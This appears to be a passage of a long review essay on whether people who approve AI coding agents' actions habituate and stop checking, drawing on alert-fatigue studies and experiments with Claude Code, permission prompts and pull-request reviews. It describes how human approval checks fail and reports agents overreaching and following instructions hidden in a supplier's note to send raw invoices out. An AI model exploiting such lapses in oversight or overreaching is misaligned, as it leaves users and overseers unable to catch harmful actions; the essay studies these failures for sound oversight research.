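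The finding on repeats may not reflect habituation, because the researchers counted a repeat only when the same clinician saw the same alert about the same patient within a year. A doctor who overrode a reminder in January because the patient refused the vaccine may have the same good reason in March. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, but only 52% when they had accepted it. Clinicians' memory of the patient would explain this gap, which habituation would not obviously produce.

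To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders from the month they appeared. Response to only one peaked early and then fell. It was a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, more of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. The researchers report no evidence of desensitisation.

Their test could easily have missed habituation. These clinicians were already seeing around 80 reminders a week in the same software, so a new one may have been a familiar stimulus in new words. If habituation to the other reminders had carried over to it, acceptance would have started low and stayed low. Monthly averages would also hide a decline that ended within the first few days. The results are stronger evidence that irrelevant alerts lower acceptance than that repetition does not lower it.

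### The cry wolf effect

Someone who has learned that an alarm is often false may respond slowly to a true one, or not at all. Researchers call this the cry wolf effect. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of air traffic control, attributes the idea to the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz.

The cry wolf effect differs from habituation in what the person has learned. Suppose two groups each hear 100 identical alarms. All the alarms are true for the first group, but half are false for the second. Habituation should reduce the response in both groups, because they have heard the same sound equally often, while the cry wolf effect should reduce it only in the second. The cry wolf effect is a form of the rational economising described earlier, although a person may overreact to a few memorable false alarms.

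The railway horn falls somewhere between the two. It is rarely false, since there is usually a yellow signal or a speed restriction, but it often requires no action. Drivers can therefore learn to expect that they won't need to act, even though the horn works perfectly.

False alarms are hard to avoid when danger is rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 pairs of nearby aircraft is on course to come too close, and a system alerts controllers to 95% of those pairs and only 1% of the others. Among 100,000 pairs, that makes 95 true alerts and 999 false ones, so 91% of the alerts are false. Air traffic researchers often call this 91% the false alert rate. In signal detection theory, the false-alarm rate is instead the share of safe pairs that trigger an alert, which here is 1%.

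#### A test with real controllers

*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) looked for the cry wolf effect in radar data from around 495 real conflict alerts, which warn a controller that two aircraft may come too close. The researchers worked out from the aircraft's tracks which alerts were true and whether the controller had changed a flight path. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, ranging from 28% to 58% between centres.

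Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But the researchers found no evidence that the extra unanswered alerts were true ones, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. The controllers were apparently ignoring alerts that needed no response. Often they had changed a flight path before the alert came.

This study of real work is good evidence that frequent false alarms need not make experts careless, but it has two limits. Even at the best centre, 28% of alerts were false, and if that were enough to produce the full effect, the study would find no difference between centres. It also had only about 270 true alerts, spread over several centres, so it could have missed a small difference.

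Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at centres handling high-altitude traffic were nuisances, based partly on how often and when controllers responded. This may be a reasonable way to count nuisance alerts, but it can't test for the cry wolf effect, because it might count a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored as a nuisance.

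Hospital wards seem to fare worse. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on devices that track patients' condition, found mostly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts. Several studies linked frequent, unspecific alerts to reduced responsiveness, and some nurses ignored alarms or switched them off.

One likely reason for the difference is that controllers are already watching the aircraft when an alert appears, so they can judge it against what they know and would often have caught the conflict without it. A nurse in another room has only the alarm until they reach the patient. But when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers depended more on the system to warn them, yet were less likely to act on its alerts.

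A developer who hasn't read the proposed command is in much the same position as the nurse, but a far higher proportion of the alerts are false. If an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong and asks the developer to confirm every action, 99% of its prompts are false alerts because the action was correct. At the worst centre that Wickens and colleagues studied, 58% of alerts were false.

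## Do people who approve AI agents' actions stop checking?

Anthropic ran the largest experiment on this question and had a commercial reason to run it. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announces that a model will review most users' commands in their place, and cites the experiment as one reason for the change.

The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They used Claude Code in a test environment rather than in their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen had changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

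The testers rejected 143 of these 1,053 seeded errors, a hit rate of 13.6%. Auto mode, where the second model does the reviewing, blocked 937, or 89.0%. Testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so requiring approval from both the model and a tester would have raised the hit rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. No other study comes as close to showing habituation to an agent's confirmation prompts, but the drop has several other possible explanations.

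### Did anyone's checking decline?

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Comparing them is fair if the timing of the command was random, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the timing. If the command appeared after a set amount of time, for example, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would mostly be the ones who click fast.

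Suppose careful testers reject 25% of dangerous commands and hasty ones reject 3%, however many prompts they have seen. If 64% of the people who got the command early were careful, but only 9% of those who got it late, testers would reject 17% of the early commands and 5% of the late ones without any tester having changed. Picking a random point in each session for the command would not fully solve this, because only long sessions have a 51st prompt, and the people in long sessions may also differ from those in short ones.

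The testers also had little reason to check under the cost-benefit rule described earlier, since a wrong command in a test environment doesn't hurt the tester. This could explain why the hit rate was low throughout. It explains the decline less well, since the stakes were just as low at the start, though testers may have taken a while to realize that nothing they approved caused trouble.

Since the command was clearly dangerous, the hit rate also suggests that people read roughly 14% of the prompts. The true share is probably higher, because some testers may have read the command and approved it anyway, thinking it couldn't hurt anything there.

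#### The missing false-alarm rate

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected ordinary, harmless commands. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the testers got worse at recognising danger or just became more willing to approve commands.

Suppose they rejected 3% of harmless commands early in a session, a figure taken from the share of all prompts that Claude Code's ordinary users reject. The table shows three ways the hit rate could then have fallen to 5%.

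| | Dangerous commands rejected | Harmless commands rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Later: only readier to approve | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Later: reading fewer prompts | 5% | 0.88% | 0.73 | 2.01 |
| Later: worse at telling them apart | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |

If false alarms fell from 3% to 0.5%, the testers' sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell dangerous commands from ordinary ones, did not change, even though they missed far more of the dangerous commands. If false alarms stayed at 3%, they had lost nearly all of that ability. The false alarm rate should be easy to collect, because the testers also answered many ordinary prompts.

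The comparison with auto mode has the same gap. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a false-alarm rate, but for different commands. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had done something dangerous beyond what the user allowed.

Some of those 52 cases were collected because an employee saw the prompt and refused, so people do sometimes stop real errors this way. Anthropic also acknowledged that auto mode is arguably worse for someone who already checks every action carefully. The testers' 13.6% is therefore a poor guide to what a careful developer catches in a project they care about.

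### What do people miss before they have had time to habituate?

Even the testers who got the dangerous command early approved it about 83% of the time, so repetition can't be the only cause. Two smaller experiments show how well people do over the first dozen or so prompts, and both report false alarms.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or reject 12 requests each, half of them malicious. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request itself reveals the problem.

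Twenty people saw a plain prompt with a short description of the action. A second group of 20 also saw the exact details of the command, such as the file and the recipient. A third group also got the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The last group got the same facts as the third, but organized around one sentence about what the action would lead to, with links to the evidence.

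The other experiment, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The agent took 18 actions, 11 of which the user's tasks required. The other seven were overreach, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group of 34 people had to approve or reject every action.

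| | Wrong actions rejected | Correct actions rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues: plain prompt | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| With exact details | 57% | 10% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| With instructions and log | 68% | 13% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| With the consequence stated | 76% | 14% | 1.77 | 0.19 |
| Yan: every action | 60% | 6% | 1.81 | 0.66 |

The d' and c values follow from the averages for each group, so they are only approximate for any one person.

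With the plain prompt, people approved 55% of the malicious requests, mostly because they lacked the evidence to recognize them. With more evidence, people got better at telling malicious requests from legitimate ones and also became less inclined to approve requests. Long repetition can't explain the approvals, because people had seen at most 14 prompts, including practice. The rarity of malicious requests can't explain them either, because half of the scored prompts were malicious. A typical decision took 16 seconds, so people weren't approving requests automatically.

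The evidence took time to read, though. The typical decision with the log took 39 seconds. Over 100 prompts a day, the log would add more than half an hour. Stating the consequence cut the typical decision to 33 seconds, but Hossain and colleagues could not establish that it led to fewer unsafe approvals than the log. They estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

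Yan's results also depend on what counts as an error. Of the people who had to approve each action themselves, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Someone who approves the phone call may just be glad of the help, so scoring that as a miss seems harsh.

#### Fewer prompts, but no more rejections

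Yan also tested two ways of showing fewer prompts. In one, a model let eight harmless actions through, and 44 people reviewed only the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. This is selective friction with an unusually good signal, because 70% of the prompts were about wrong actions, compared with 39% when people saw every action. This group blocked 54% of the overreach, slightly less than the 60% blocked by people who saw every action. People who know that errors are common should be readier to reject, but ten prompts without feedback may not be enough for anyone to notice.

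Another 35 people set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% among people who saw every action.

Part of that gap could be selection, since people who had chosen "never" did not see the prompts they would have rejected. But this group also blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach in total, even counting what the "never" rules stopped. Yan recruited some of the group later, without random assignment, so the comparison calls for some caution. People who had written rules may have felt the dangerous cases were already dealt with. The session took about 11 minutes, so the experiment can't show how either arrangement affects people after a month.

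### What users do with real prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and considers this a sign that many click reflexively. But careful reviewers could approve just as many if the agent were reliable. An earlier Anthropic post put the rate at 93%, but the rise doesn't show that users became careless, because the agent may have improved.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. The contrast with commands fits habituation better than fatigue. A tired user should approve both without checking, but a user who had habituated to the command box could still read a plan, because it looks different.

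The difference in rejection rates between plans and commands also fits other explanations. Plans may be wrong more often than commands, and rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes. If 39% of plans needed changes and 3% of commands were wrong, a reviewer who made no mistakes would reject them at those rates.

Users may also approve commands quickly because they have already checked the plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Relying on the plan saves a lot of reading, but it fails when the agent goes beyond the plan or follows instructions hidden in a file it read.

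Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people who rely on automation for long enough lose the skills they need to supervise it. This differs from habituation, because a developer who has lost these skills could read every prompt and still miss the errors. Their paper is an argument based on other people's research and has no new measurements of agent users.

#### Turning the prompts off

Many users no longer see most of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because Python can delete files as easily as a shell command can. Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission prompts, and that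 25% of interactive sessions start in that mode.

Writing a rule or switching modes is a deliberate choice, so this looks more like saving effort than habituation. The two could be connected, since someone who notices that they no longer read the prompts has little reason to keep them. The 97% figure also covers only the prompts that are left, so it doesn't show how people who turned theirs off would have answered.

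From May to June 2026, Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is some evidence that approval prompts often fail to stop real damage. It's weaker evidence that they work less well than auto mode, because users chose the mode themselves. Anthropic recommends that people review actions themselves when they make high-stakes changes to live systems, so anyone who follows that advice will do their riskiest work in manual mode.

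### Do reviewers of agents' code become more lenient?

Coding agents also submit finished work for review. On GitHub, a website where developers share code, an agent can open a pull request, which is a proposed change that someone can review before it becomes part of the project. The reviewer can approve it, request changes or just comment. Reviewing a pull request takes longer than answering a confirmation prompt, and a bad change is usually easier to undo than a deleted folder. But GitHub keeps a public record, so researchers can follow the same reviewers for months.

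Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests, made over seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. They split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the earlier halves to 36.8% in the later ones. About 52% of reviewers approved more often in the later half, 28% approved less often, and the rest did not change.

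Most reviews only contained comments, so an approval rate near one third does not mean that reviewers rejected the other two thirds. Requests for changes are closer to a rejection, and these fell by half, from 11.2% to 5.6%.

#### A rise of 7 points or of 14.5?

Yu and colleagues also give a much larger figure, 14.5 percentage points. They sorted the reviews into ten groups by the reviewer's experience at the time, and the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the least experienced group to 42.4% in the most experienced.

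The two figures differ mostly because the larger one compares the two ends of the range, while the smaller one compares the averages of the two halves. The first five groups average 29.3% and the last five 36.7%, a difference of 7.4 points, which is close to the smaller figure.

The larger figure could also be inflated, depending on how the researchers formed the groups. They describe ordering all the reviews by whether each was a person's first, second, third and so on, then dividing that list into tenths. If they did exactly this, the last tenth includes only people who did many reviews and leaves out the typical reviewer, who did 17. If the busiest reviewers were more lenient from the start, the approval rate would rise across the groups even if nobody became more lenient. The comparison of halves avoids this problem because it compares each person with themselves.

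#### Less effort or better code?

Comments on specific lines of code also fell 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, while the typical delay between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned to trust the agents for good reason. They may have had too much work and taken longer to decide, but still approved. Or they may have habituated and stopped looking closely. The researchers favour habituation, mainly because the people whose approvals rose the most also tended to cut their comments the most. They argue that reviewers who had only gained trust would have approved more but inspected the code just as thoroughly.

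I find this argument unconvincing as stated: comments measure the faults someone writes about, not how hard they looked.

If the agents' code improved, a reviewer who read every line would find less to comment on and would approve more of it. Approvals also tend to need fewer comments than other reviews. Suppose an approval comes with 0.2 comments on average and any other review with 1.32. If approvals then rose from 27.9% to 42.4% of reviews, the average would fall from 1.01 comments to about 0.85. That would explain three quarters of the observed drop even if people read as closely as before.

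The delay isn't much help in judging how long reviewers spent reading either, because it includes the time the pull request spent waiting. A reviewer who gets to it after 13 hours may read it for 30 seconds or an hour. Changes in delay were also not reliably related to changes in approval, so the workload explanation has little support.

Yu and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the rise in approvals of agents' pull requests. The pull requests did not get smaller over the seven months. Reviewers did not become more lenient in general, since the approval rate for pull requests by humans in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. They also report that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did. That result is fragile because reviewers gain experience as time passes, and 17 reviews are not many for separating the two effects.

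The comparison with human work counts somewhat against habituation. Pull requests by humans and by agents appear on the same kind of page with the same buttons, so habituation to the page should have affected reviews of both. Reviewers seem instead to have changed their minds about agents in particular, which fits learned trust better. That trust may have been justified, because all four of the main agents in the study received updates during 2025 that could have improved their code. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so nobody can tell whether the extra approvals let through more bad code.

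### What developers say about it

Developers' accounts suggest that several of these processes happen at once. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions on permission requests.

Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approve by default, but 47.7% said they read requests carefully. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar things, and said, "So after that, I stopped caring". The interviewee may have become habituated to a familiar prompt or reasonably concluded that the requests were harmless, and may not know which.

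Others gave reasons that have little to do with repetition. Some were in a hurry to deliver something. Some paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do limited damage. Under the cost-benefit rule, people should pay less attention there.

Many also said they choose what to check. Of those surveyed, 76.6% look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56.1% would never grant an agent full administrator access. People who really do this will catch many more dangerous commands than someone who reads prompts at random. Anthropic's testers evidently did not check this way, since they approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. They were different people in an artificial setting, but the gap is large enough to make the survey answers look optimistic.

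There is good reason to doubt such answers, because people can't remember prompts they didn't notice and few like to admit that they approve things unread. Salerno and colleagues think the reported share of people who have become less careful is probably an underestimate. The participants were also volunteers, many of them from online communities, and may have had stronger opinions about permissions than most people.

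#### When something goes wrong

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files or being vulnerable to such misuse. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and checked its labels.

They judged that user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information (a report could count under both). One such prompt was for `python3 setup.py`, which, like `npm test`, runs code that the prompt doesn't show.

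The largest group therefore consists mainly of people who had switched the prompts off, not people who looked at one and missed the danger. Zhong and colleagues plausibly attribute switching them off to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session, but the reports can't show whether those users had habituated first. Users who clicked "Yes" without reading may also leave that out of public complaints about an agent. The collection contains only failures, so it can't show how many errors people caught.

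Noticing harm could make users start checking again. In the reports where the researchers could tell, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% had not noticed at all. The real share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because people rarely report what they haven't noticed.

### Experienced users approve less but interrupt more

Some users who approve actions without reading them may be checking the agent's work in other ways. Anthropic's data on Claude Code, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), show that experienced users interrupt the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users. Experienced users also let more sessions run on automatic approval. New users do so in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

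Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each action before it happens, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting. The survey by Salerno and colleagues fits this interpretation: 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent as it works, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end.

If Anthropic is right, a falling rate of careful approvals can make supervision seem to have declined more than it has. Habituation to the prompt alone would not explain why people interrupt more. But The Decoder is more sceptical and points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The increase could also come from longer turns. If a new user's turn contains 5 actions and an experienced user's contains 20, interrupting 5% and 9% of turns means that the new user interrupts once per 100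 actions and the experienced user about once per 220, less than half as often.

The people who keep using Claude Code for hundreds of sessions may also have been different from the start, so the comparison doesn't show that individuals changed. People also interrupt to add a detail or because they've changed their minds, so an interruption doesn't always mean they caught an error. To find out whether watching works as well as approving, researchers would have to plant errors and count how many each method catches before they do damage. Watching should work fairly well when an agent goes wrong slowly, but a single command can delete a folder before anyone can interrupt.

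## How can learning across blocks hide or imitate habituation?

To test whether people check less as prompts repeat, researchers can divide a session into blocks, plant errors in each and compare how many errors people catch. But people also learn during the session, so neither a drop in the second block nor a steady number reliably shows whether they have habituated. By then they know the task better, and some may have guessed that the researchers are planting errors.

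### Five changes in one number

Between two blocks, practice may make people better at recognising errors, habituation may make them look less closely, and fatigue may make them worse at everything. The planted errors in the second block may also happen to be easier or harder to spot. And someone who has already run into a planted error may expect more of them and check harder. A researcher who compares the two blocks sees only the sum:

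change in detection = practice − habituation − fatigue + easier errors + suspicion

Percentages are awkward for this kind of sum because a person who catches 95% of errors can't gain another 20 points. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, avoid this problem. A person who catches half of errors has odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. Catching 73% of errors corresponds to log-odds of 1, catching 88% to log-odds of 2, and catching 27% to log-odds of −1.

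Here are three invented groups whose detection rises by the same amount:

| | Practice | Habituation | Fatigue | Easier errors | Suspicion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Group A** | +1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.0 |
| **Group B** | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| **Group C** | +1.5 | −1.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.7 | +1.0 |

Group C has habituated heavily and group A not at all, but their scores are identical.

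In the equation above, practice means only the gain, which is narrower than the usual definition. The glossary of McGraw Hill's *Research Methods in Psychology* defines practice effects as the sum of positive factors, such as familiarity with the task, and negative ones, such as boredom. On that definition, habituation could be part of the practice effect, and a practice effect of zero could hide a lot of habituation if gains offset it.

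Adding the terms is also a simplification. Someone who has stopped reading prompts gets no more practice at reading them, so strong habituation should reduce the gain from practice.

### Programmers who caught more errors the second time

An experiment with a coding agent shows how large the gain between blocks can be. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, to complete six short tasks with the agent. In each task, the agent wrote one function, such as one that adds up a gym member's charges and refunds. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent or edit the code. They also had to run automatic checks, which they knew covered only basic functionality.

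The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent got one task right and made an obvious mistake in another, which the checks caught. In the remaining task, it made a mistake that the checks missed, which the researchers call a silent defect. In the billing task, for example, the function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could expose this defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

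After the first round, participants saw how their three solutions had done. Then they did the second round, with different tasks but the same order of correct code, silent defect and obvious mistake.

They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51.4%), a rise of about 1.0 in log-odds. Treating the 71 tasks as independent gives a 95% interval for that rise of roughly 0.03 to 2.0.

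#### What caused the rise?

Practice is one likely cause. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got with each silent defect:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Did any checking beyond the required checks | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
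| Fixed it | 28% | 51% |

People checked about as often in both rounds, but they checked better in the second. They improved most clearly at understanding what they saw. Among people whose checks produced evidence of the defect, 11 of 15 recognised it in the first round and 19 of 20 did in the second.

Suspicion could produce the same improvement, because a person who expects a defect is more likely to read an odd result as one. One participant felt sure about all three tasks in the first round but failed one. They told the researchers that this suggested "there might be a trap in the questions" and that they had checked more thoroughly afterwards. This was a sensible response to the results screen, which developers don't get at work.

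The paper doesn't report how often people wrongly called correct code faulty. That rate would help distinguish the effects of practice from those of suspicion, because suspicion should raise it but practice wouldn't necessarily do so.

Of the five terms, the difficulty of the defects is the easiest to underestimate. Only 1 of 12 people fixed the defect in a task about overlapping class times, while 9 of 12 fixed the one in the billing task. If everyone had faced the class-time defect first and the billing defect second, detection would have risen from 8% to 75% without anyone changing. That is a rise of 3.5 in log-odds, more than three times the rise the researchers observed.

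The researchers guarded against this by varying which set of tasks came first. The two sets were also about equally hard, with 14 of 36 defects fixed in one and 14 of 35 in the other. The difference between rounds remained after adjusting for the task (p = 0.009), so difficulty probably doesn't explain much of it. But varying task order can't separate practice from suspicion or fatigue, because all three can affect the second round whichever tasks come first.

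There was only slight evidence of fatigue. Two participants had no recorded outcome for their sixth and last task. One of them had not acted on the final silent defect, and counting that as a miss would lower the second round's detection rate from 51.4% to 50%.

The experiment also cannot show how much people habituated. Participants saw no confirmation prompts, the agent's changes went straight into the file, and six tasks of several minutes each involved little repetition. The size of the rise is still useful to anyone studying confirmation prompts. If one short round and a results screen can raise the log-odds of detection by about 1.0, an experiment on prompts could easily include a gain that large, and habituation would have to outweigh it before detection fell.

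#### What happened just before the error

Detection also seemed to depend on what people had seen a few minutes earlier. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came directly after an obvious mistake, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check harder, but that the effect fades after a single success. This resembles dishabituation, although people would behave the same way if they had briefly revised their opinion of the agent.

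The evidence for such rapid fading is weak. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from only six. Skill varied between participants, from beginners who fixed 17% of silent defects to advanced programmers who fixed 57%, so one or two weak programmers among the six would matter. The groups also faced different tasks, and although the difference remained after adjusting for this (p = 0.020), only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups.

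The paper's totals are also slightly inconsistent. It reports that 40% of defects were fixed after an obvious mistake, which would be 14 of 35, but the two groups add up to 13. This probably doesn't weaken the result, because the paper's p-value of 0.023 for the comparison fits 13 of 24 better than 12 of 24.

A bigger problem is that 9% is lower than a fading effect would predict. When the silent defect came before the obvious mistake in a round, participants fixed 39%. If a visible failure made people more careful and the effect then wore off, the rate should have returned to about 39%. With six people, chance seems a more likely explanation for at least part of the gap.

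If the effect is real, it complicates any comparison between blocks. Suppose an agent happens to crash just before most of the planted errors in the second block but not in the first. Detection could then rise because of the timing of the crashes, even if people were habituating throughout.

### A flat line can hide a large loss

Suppose people catch 27.8% of planted errors in their first block, as in the first round of that study. By the second block, practice has raised their log-odds of catching an error by 1.0, and habituation to the prompt has lowered them by 1.0. They again catch 27.8%, so a researcher comparing the two blocks concludes that repeating the prompt did no harm.

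A second group learns just as much but doesn't habituate, perhaps because its prompts are rarer. Its log-odds of catching an error rise from −0.96 to 0.04, so it catches about 51% in the second block. Without habituation, the first group would therefore have caught about 23 more of every 100 planted errors in that block. The first group's results alone don't reveal this loss, because they don't show how much the group would have improved without habituation.

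The balance can change in a longer experiment because people usually learn most at the start, as Logan's power function implies, while habituation to a very frequent prompt may keep building up. If practice adds only 0.3 in a third block and habituation subtracts another 1.0, detection drops from 27.8% to about 16%. On a graph, checking would appear to hold steady for two blocks and then collapse, even though habituation continued at the same rate throughout and only the learning that had masked it slowed.

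In the app store experiment, the share of risky apps that students rejected fell from 87% to 55%, a drop of 1.7 in log-odds. If students were also getting better at spotting the four forbidden permissions, whatever lowered the rejection rate had an effect larger than 1.7. That improvement was probably small, though, since everyone had passed a quiz on those permissions before starting.

Ancker and colleagues followed clinicians' responses to six new reminders and found no general decline in acceptance over the months. Clinicians may still have habituated to the reminders, because learning when each one was useful could have kept the acceptance rate steady.

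In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so an earlier one could not have made anyone suspicious. Testers who saw it late could still have had more practice with the prompts than those who saw it early. If that practice helped them recognise danger, the fall from 17% to 5% understates the effect of whatever counteracted that benefit.

### Faster answers can come from skill

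Learning can also make people look habituated when they aren't. Faster answers are the most common sign that people have stopped checking, but people get faster at almost anything they practise.

Psychologists often study this with the drift-diffusion model, which treats a quick decision between two answers as gathering evidence until there is enough for one of them. The average speed at which evidence builds up is called the drift rate, and the amount a person requires is called the boundary separation. A high boundary separation makes a person slower and more careful about both answers, whereas the criterion, c, describes a lean towards one. The rest of the response time is spent seeing the stimulus and pressing the key.

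Someone can therefore speed up by requiring less evidence, which is closer to what people mean by carelessness, or by collecting evidence faster, which is skill. *Mechanisms of Training-Related Change in Processing Speed* applied the model to 20 sessions of training on three tasks, with feedback after every trial. Participants lowered their boundaries mostly at the beginning of training, but kept getting faster at collecting evidence until the later sessions.

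Even a lower boundary can be an improvement. According to *Stability and Change in Diffusion Model Parameters over Two Years*, earlier research found that people are often too cautious when a task is new and then relax towards a better balance of speed and accuracy. Similarly, a developer who spends 40 seconds on a prompt to run `npm test` on their first day with a coding agent, and four seconds a week later, may have been too cautious at first.

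#### A million mammograms

The best evidence that experts can speed up safely comes from breast screening in England. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed how 360 experts read mammograms from more than a million women. The experts worked at their own pace and chose when to take breaks.

| | First case after a break | 200th case without a break |
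|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 73.7 seconds | 55.1 seconds |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.66% | 3.24% |
| Cancers detected | | No reliable change |

By the 200th case, the experts were spending a quarter less time on each woman's images. They were also sending fewer women for further tests because they were raising fewer false alarms. Differences between the earlier and later women can't easily explain this, because in part of the data two experts read the same cases in opposite orders and both sped up as they went along.

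The researchers recommend uninterrupted sessions whose length the experts choose, even though the timing data look very much like habituation. Reading time fell with repetition, partly recovered after a break, and recovered more after a longer one. Someone with only those times could reasonably have concluded that the experts were paying less and less attention and needed more rest.

The measurements fit a stricter threshold for recalling a woman, with no change in sensitivity (d'), and the researchers don't claim that the experts became better at recognising cancer during a session. The stricter threshold apparently led the experts to miss few additional cancers because they were so willing to recall women at the start that the women they later chose not to recall had only minimal signs.

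The same shift could do more harm elsewhere. *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, a study of about three million readings in organised mammography screening, estimated that radiologists caught 88.7% of cancers at the tenth position in a batch and 87.7% at the sixtieth. The study questions whether this small drop matters clinically.

The raw counts from that study would have looked much more alarming. Radiologists correctly flagged about 7.2 cancers per 1,000 readings in the first three positions and 3.8 after position 66. But missed cancers per 1,000 readings also fell slightly, though not reliably. Much of the apparent drop in detection therefore seems to reflect fewer cancers late in the batch rather than worse reading.

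#### The same speed-up, opposite results

Getting faster doesn't prove that people have become more skilled either. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six laboratory studies in which participants read sets of medical images. In every study with timing data, participants got 9% to 23% faster over a session, but their accuracy did not change in a consistent direction.

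Over 27 mammograms, the share of cancers that readers caught rose by 15 percentage points, and they also cleared more of the healthy cases correctly. Over 100 chest scans, the share of lung nodules that readers caught fell by 41 percentage points. Half of those scans contained a nodule, so rarity doesn't explain the misses. The chest session was much longer and used a different kind of image, so the comparison doesn't show why one group improved and the other got worse. But reading times followed nearly the same pattern in both sessions, so timing alone would not have distinguished the improvement from the decline.

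In the programming experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must be a result of catching the defect rather than a cause of it, because a person who finds a defect then has to fix it and test the new code.

### Why reversing the order may not help

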